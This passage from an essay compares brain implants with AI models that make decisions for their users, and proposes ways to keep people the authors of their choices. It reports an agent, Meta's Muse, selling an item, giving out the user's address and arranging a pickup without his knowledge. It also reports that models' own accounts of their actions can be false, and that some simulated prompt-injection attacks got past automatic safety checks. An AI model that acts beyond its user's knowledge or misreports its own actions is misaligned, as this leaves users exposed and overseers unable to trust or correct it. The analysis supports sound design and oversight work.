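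Fewer and more informative approval requests might work better. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests telling users how hard an action would be to undo, and asking for extra confirmation when it can't be undone.

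Another option is to ask people to approve a whole plan, as some agents covered in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) already do. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes but only 3% of single requests. This shows that people use the chance to object to plans, but not that they read them more carefully, since a plan contains more to disagree with. Joel's assistant could propose that for a month it will decline work events and show him every invitation from a friend. He would spend a minute on the plan and might still overlook a bad idea in it.

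### Asking for the user's aims first

An assistant could ask Joel what he wants from his evenings before it drafts anything. This would address the problem the writers had when their assistant filtered which reasons came to mind. It would also let an assistant that knows only his habits learn that he wants to change them.

The evidence is indirect, but it comes from research on AI use. People who received a finished analysis before preparing for a negotiation felt less ownership than people who talked the problem through with a chatbot. To test the idea directly, researchers could give two groups the same assistant, have it ask only one group about their aims before making suggestions, and compare the groups' decisions a few months later.

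A question can steer people too. Joel might sincerely say yes to both "Do you want to protect your free time?" and "Do you want to see more of your friends?", even though they lead toward different choices. Questions also take time, so they make most sense for recurring decisions, where one answer can guide many later actions.

### A record of who proposed and who decided

Most people can't reliably remember, a week later, which ideas came from an AI, but a record could preserve that information. For Joel's refusal, it might show that the assistant wrote the message, based it on eleven earlier refusals, and sent it under his "routine" permission. It might also show that Joel first opened the message that evening. If he had approved the message, the record would also show whether he had read Nadia's invitation first.

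The software that carries out the actions should keep this record, because a model's own account of what it did may be false. Closed-loop stimulators are a partial precedent, since their records let a doctor check whether the current changed on the day a patient acted strangely. The experiments on memory don't show that a record would change what people do. Joel would probably never read a full log, though he might read a monthly summary showing that he had seen no friends since March.

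A detailed history of someone's hesitations and changes of mind is a privacy risk, because it would be valuable to an advertiser, an employer or a divorce lawyer. Users should therefore be able to delete it, even though being able to delete it makes it less useful as evidence.

### Periods without the assistant

The Dutch patient's doctors switched off his stimulator to find out what he wanted. Someone who uses an assistant could similarly turn it off for a week and compare that week's choices with their usual ones. But the user would mostly notice the extra work, and might miss a deadline.

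A less disruptive version would hide some of the assistant's suggestions. Suppose Joel receives 40 invitations in six months (the figures are invented). He has to answer ten of them, chosen at random, before he sees a draft.

| | Invitations | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Draft refusal already on the screen | 30 | 3 (10%) |
| No draft until he has answered | 10 | 5 (50%) |

If the drafts made no difference, he would accept five or more of the ten about once in 70 tries. If he did accept that many, he would have good reason to think the drafts were influencing him. He could not have learned this by asking himself whether he felt in control.

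The comparison lets him look at both sets of answers and decide which he prefers, but it can't show which are more truly his. He may accept more invitations without a draft because he finds it awkward to write a refusal, in which case the assistant is helping him do what he wants.

This proposal is an inference from evidence on brain implants and still needs to be tested with assistants. It also isn't suitable for all implants. Some people with Parkinson's disease have nearly died after their stimulation stopped, so nobody should schedule a week without it to learn about their authentic preferences.

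### Help that builds skill

An assistant can give a hint, or ask the user to try first and then comment on the attempt. This is meant to prevent the loss of skill and persistence described in the previous section. The experiments in that section offer some evidence that hints and tutoring work better than ready answers, but only for schoolwork.

Such help is slower, and it would be maddening for someone who only wants to renew a permit. It seems worth the trouble for skills the user wants to keep or needs for supervising the assistant. Joel doesn't have to practice writing refusals, but he should probably stay in practice at deciding which friends to see.

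### An exit plan

When there was no longer a good way to keep Leggett's implant, her neurologist told her it had to come out. Tavallaii and colleagues want surgeons to ask before the operation what will happen if the trial ends or somebody buys the company. They note that people with spinal cord stimulators faced a similar problem when the manufacturer Nuvectra collapsed in 2019.

A plan for an assistant could commit the company to giving several months' notice before it withdraws a model, and to providing a file that another company's assistant can read. The file should include the facts the assistant has stored and, in plain language, the preferences it has inferred. If Joel read there that he "declines dinners, including with close friends", he could correct it long before he wanted to leave.

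This proposal rests mainly on what happened to implant patients, though the protests over GPT-4o also support it. Keeping an old model running for a few users is expensive. A stranger who got hold of a written profile could also learn Joel's weaknesses more easily.

### What Muse, dots and Claude do now

GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports, based on the company's announcement, that Meta requires a separate approval for each purchase Muse makes, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method. If this works as Meta describes, it would have stopped the purchase of Marta's vacuum cleaner at the checkout.

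An assistant can also cause trouble without buying anything. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes how Matt Robb used Muse to sell something on Facebook Marketplace. According to Robb's screenshots, Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup, and Robb did not realize that anyone was coming. Meta said it was investigating. It was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or Robb had already granted them. Either way, a rule about purchases could not have helped, because Robb was the seller.

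OpenAI makes a broader promise about dots in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), which says the company helps "keep important decisions in your hands". It describes Custom Rules, which let users set their preferences, and a separate check before dots act. Yan's results are a reason not to rely on the rules alone. OpenAI uses a similar check in its programming agent, and *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) cautions against treating it as a guarantee of security.

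Anthropic has gone furthest in replacing approvals. In October 2026, it announced that an automatic check would become the default in most Claude apps on several paid plans. In its study of the 1,053 testers, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Outside companies have also examined it, one on commission from Anthropic. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack three Claude models with hidden instructions and never succeeded. Apollo Research still got about 7% of its simulated attacks past the check after Anthropic strengthened it.

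These tests measure safety much better than authorship, because an assistant could never do anything dangerous and still make most of its user's decisions. An automatic check flags actions that are destructive, irreversible or contrary to what the user asked for. Joel's polite refusal was harmless by that standard, and he had given permission for routine messages, so the check would probably have allowed it.

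The tool Anthropic introduced in July 2026 for reflecting on one's use of Claude is closer to what Joel needs, because he can learn more from a pattern than from one refusal. But the ratings that Sharma and colleagues analyzed suggest that people may look back with satisfaction on conversations in which they risked handing over their judgement. Anthropic also earns money when people use Claude, so the company has little reason to encourage them to use it less. A good outside test would measure whether people delegate differently after using the tool, not just whether they like it.

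### A regular review with someone else

An implant patient's check-up usually covers symptoms and settings. In *Mapping the Dimensions of Agency* (2021), Schönau, Goering and colleagues offered a way to broaden these check-ups. Their "Agency Map" combines four concerns that researchers had mostly studied separately: responsibility, privacy, authenticity and trust. They argue that each affects the others. For example, a patient who doesn't trust a robotic arm may feel less responsible for what it does.

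The map is a theoretical framework, but a clinician could use it as a checklist at regular visits. Joel could go through it once a year with a friend:

- Has the assistant done anything you would not want to answer for?
- What does it know that you wish it didn't?
- Do the choices it made for you look like yours?
- When did you last check its work, and what did you find?

A friend might remember that Joel used to enjoy company. Richter points out that researchers assess the effects of BCIs mainly through patients' own testimony, and Joel's answers would have the same weaknesses as that testimony. The record of who made each decision would help in the conversation.

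### Duties and laws

A fiduciary is someone, such as a lawyer or trustee, whom the law requires to put another person's interests first. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose that AI models that interpret brain signals should owe their users a fiduciary's loyalty, care and confidentiality, because users can't observe how the model reads their signals and so can't tell whose interests it serves. They want developers to build these duties into the system with what they call a guardian model, supported by laws and oversight bodies.

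The same argument applies to assistants. According to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026), Meta promises to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising. That helps with confidentiality, but a duty of loyalty requires more. Meta plans to take a cut of transactions, so it would earn money if Muse suggested a new vacuum cleaner and the user bought it, but nothing if Muse mentioned the sister's spare. A human fiduciary would normally have to avoid this conflict of interest, or disclose it and get the client's consent.

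Fiduciary duties for AI models are only a proposal so far, and they wouldn't be enough to protect authorship. An assistant that always acted in Joel's interest could still make all of his decisions for him.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has, since February 2025, banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. Since August 2025, companies that break the ban have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The act's introductory text mentions brain-machine interfaces as something that could make subliminal techniques easier.

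But the conditions are strict. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to, so a missed dinner would not count. A company that secretly steered lonely people into ruinous purchases might well break the law, but one whose assistant slightly changed a million people's tastes probably would not. It would also be hard to prove what any of those people would otherwise have chosen.

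UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls on governments to protect freedom of thought and mental privacy. It is not legally binding, but it may influence the laws governments write. It covers neurotechnology such as Ruth's stimulator and Tomas's speech decoder, but not an assistant that learns about Joel from his mail.

### Could protecting authorship become paternalism?

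Joel might resent all this. He is an adult, he finds invitations tedious, and he didn't ask anyone to protect him from his own software. A law that forced him to answer questions about his values every month would treat him as a patient although he isn't ill. It would also take away his choice of which decisions to bother with.

The objection is stronger for people who depend on their devices. Brad Smith would struggle to keep up with conversations during a scheduled week without Grok. Merner's patients wanted less control of their stimulators as their lives improved, so a doctor who insisted that they program the devices themselves would have put an ideal of autonomy ahead of their interests.

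John Stuart Mill suggested a reply in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge without knowing it's unsafe, we may hold him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if he knows the bridge is risky and wants to cross anyway, we should only warn him. Most of the designs above can work as warnings. A record or a few hidden drafts would show Joel what his assistant is doing to his choices, and he could then carry on as before. He should also be able to turn these features off. A law could guarantee that and still require companies to offer them.

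This reply doesn't fully remove the difficulty, because somebody has to decide whether the protections start on or off, and many users will keep the default. But companies already make that choice for every setting, so leaving the protections off steers people too. Overruling a user is much harder to justify than setting a default, because a contented user who delegates a great deal still has the capacity to decide, unlike the Dutch patient while he was manic.

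Some protections are for people other than the user. Nadia never agreed to deal with Joel's assistant, and she may draw conclusions about their friendship from a message he hadn't read. Labeling the message as sent by software would give her a reason to phone him and ask whether he really can't come, without restricting what he may delegate.
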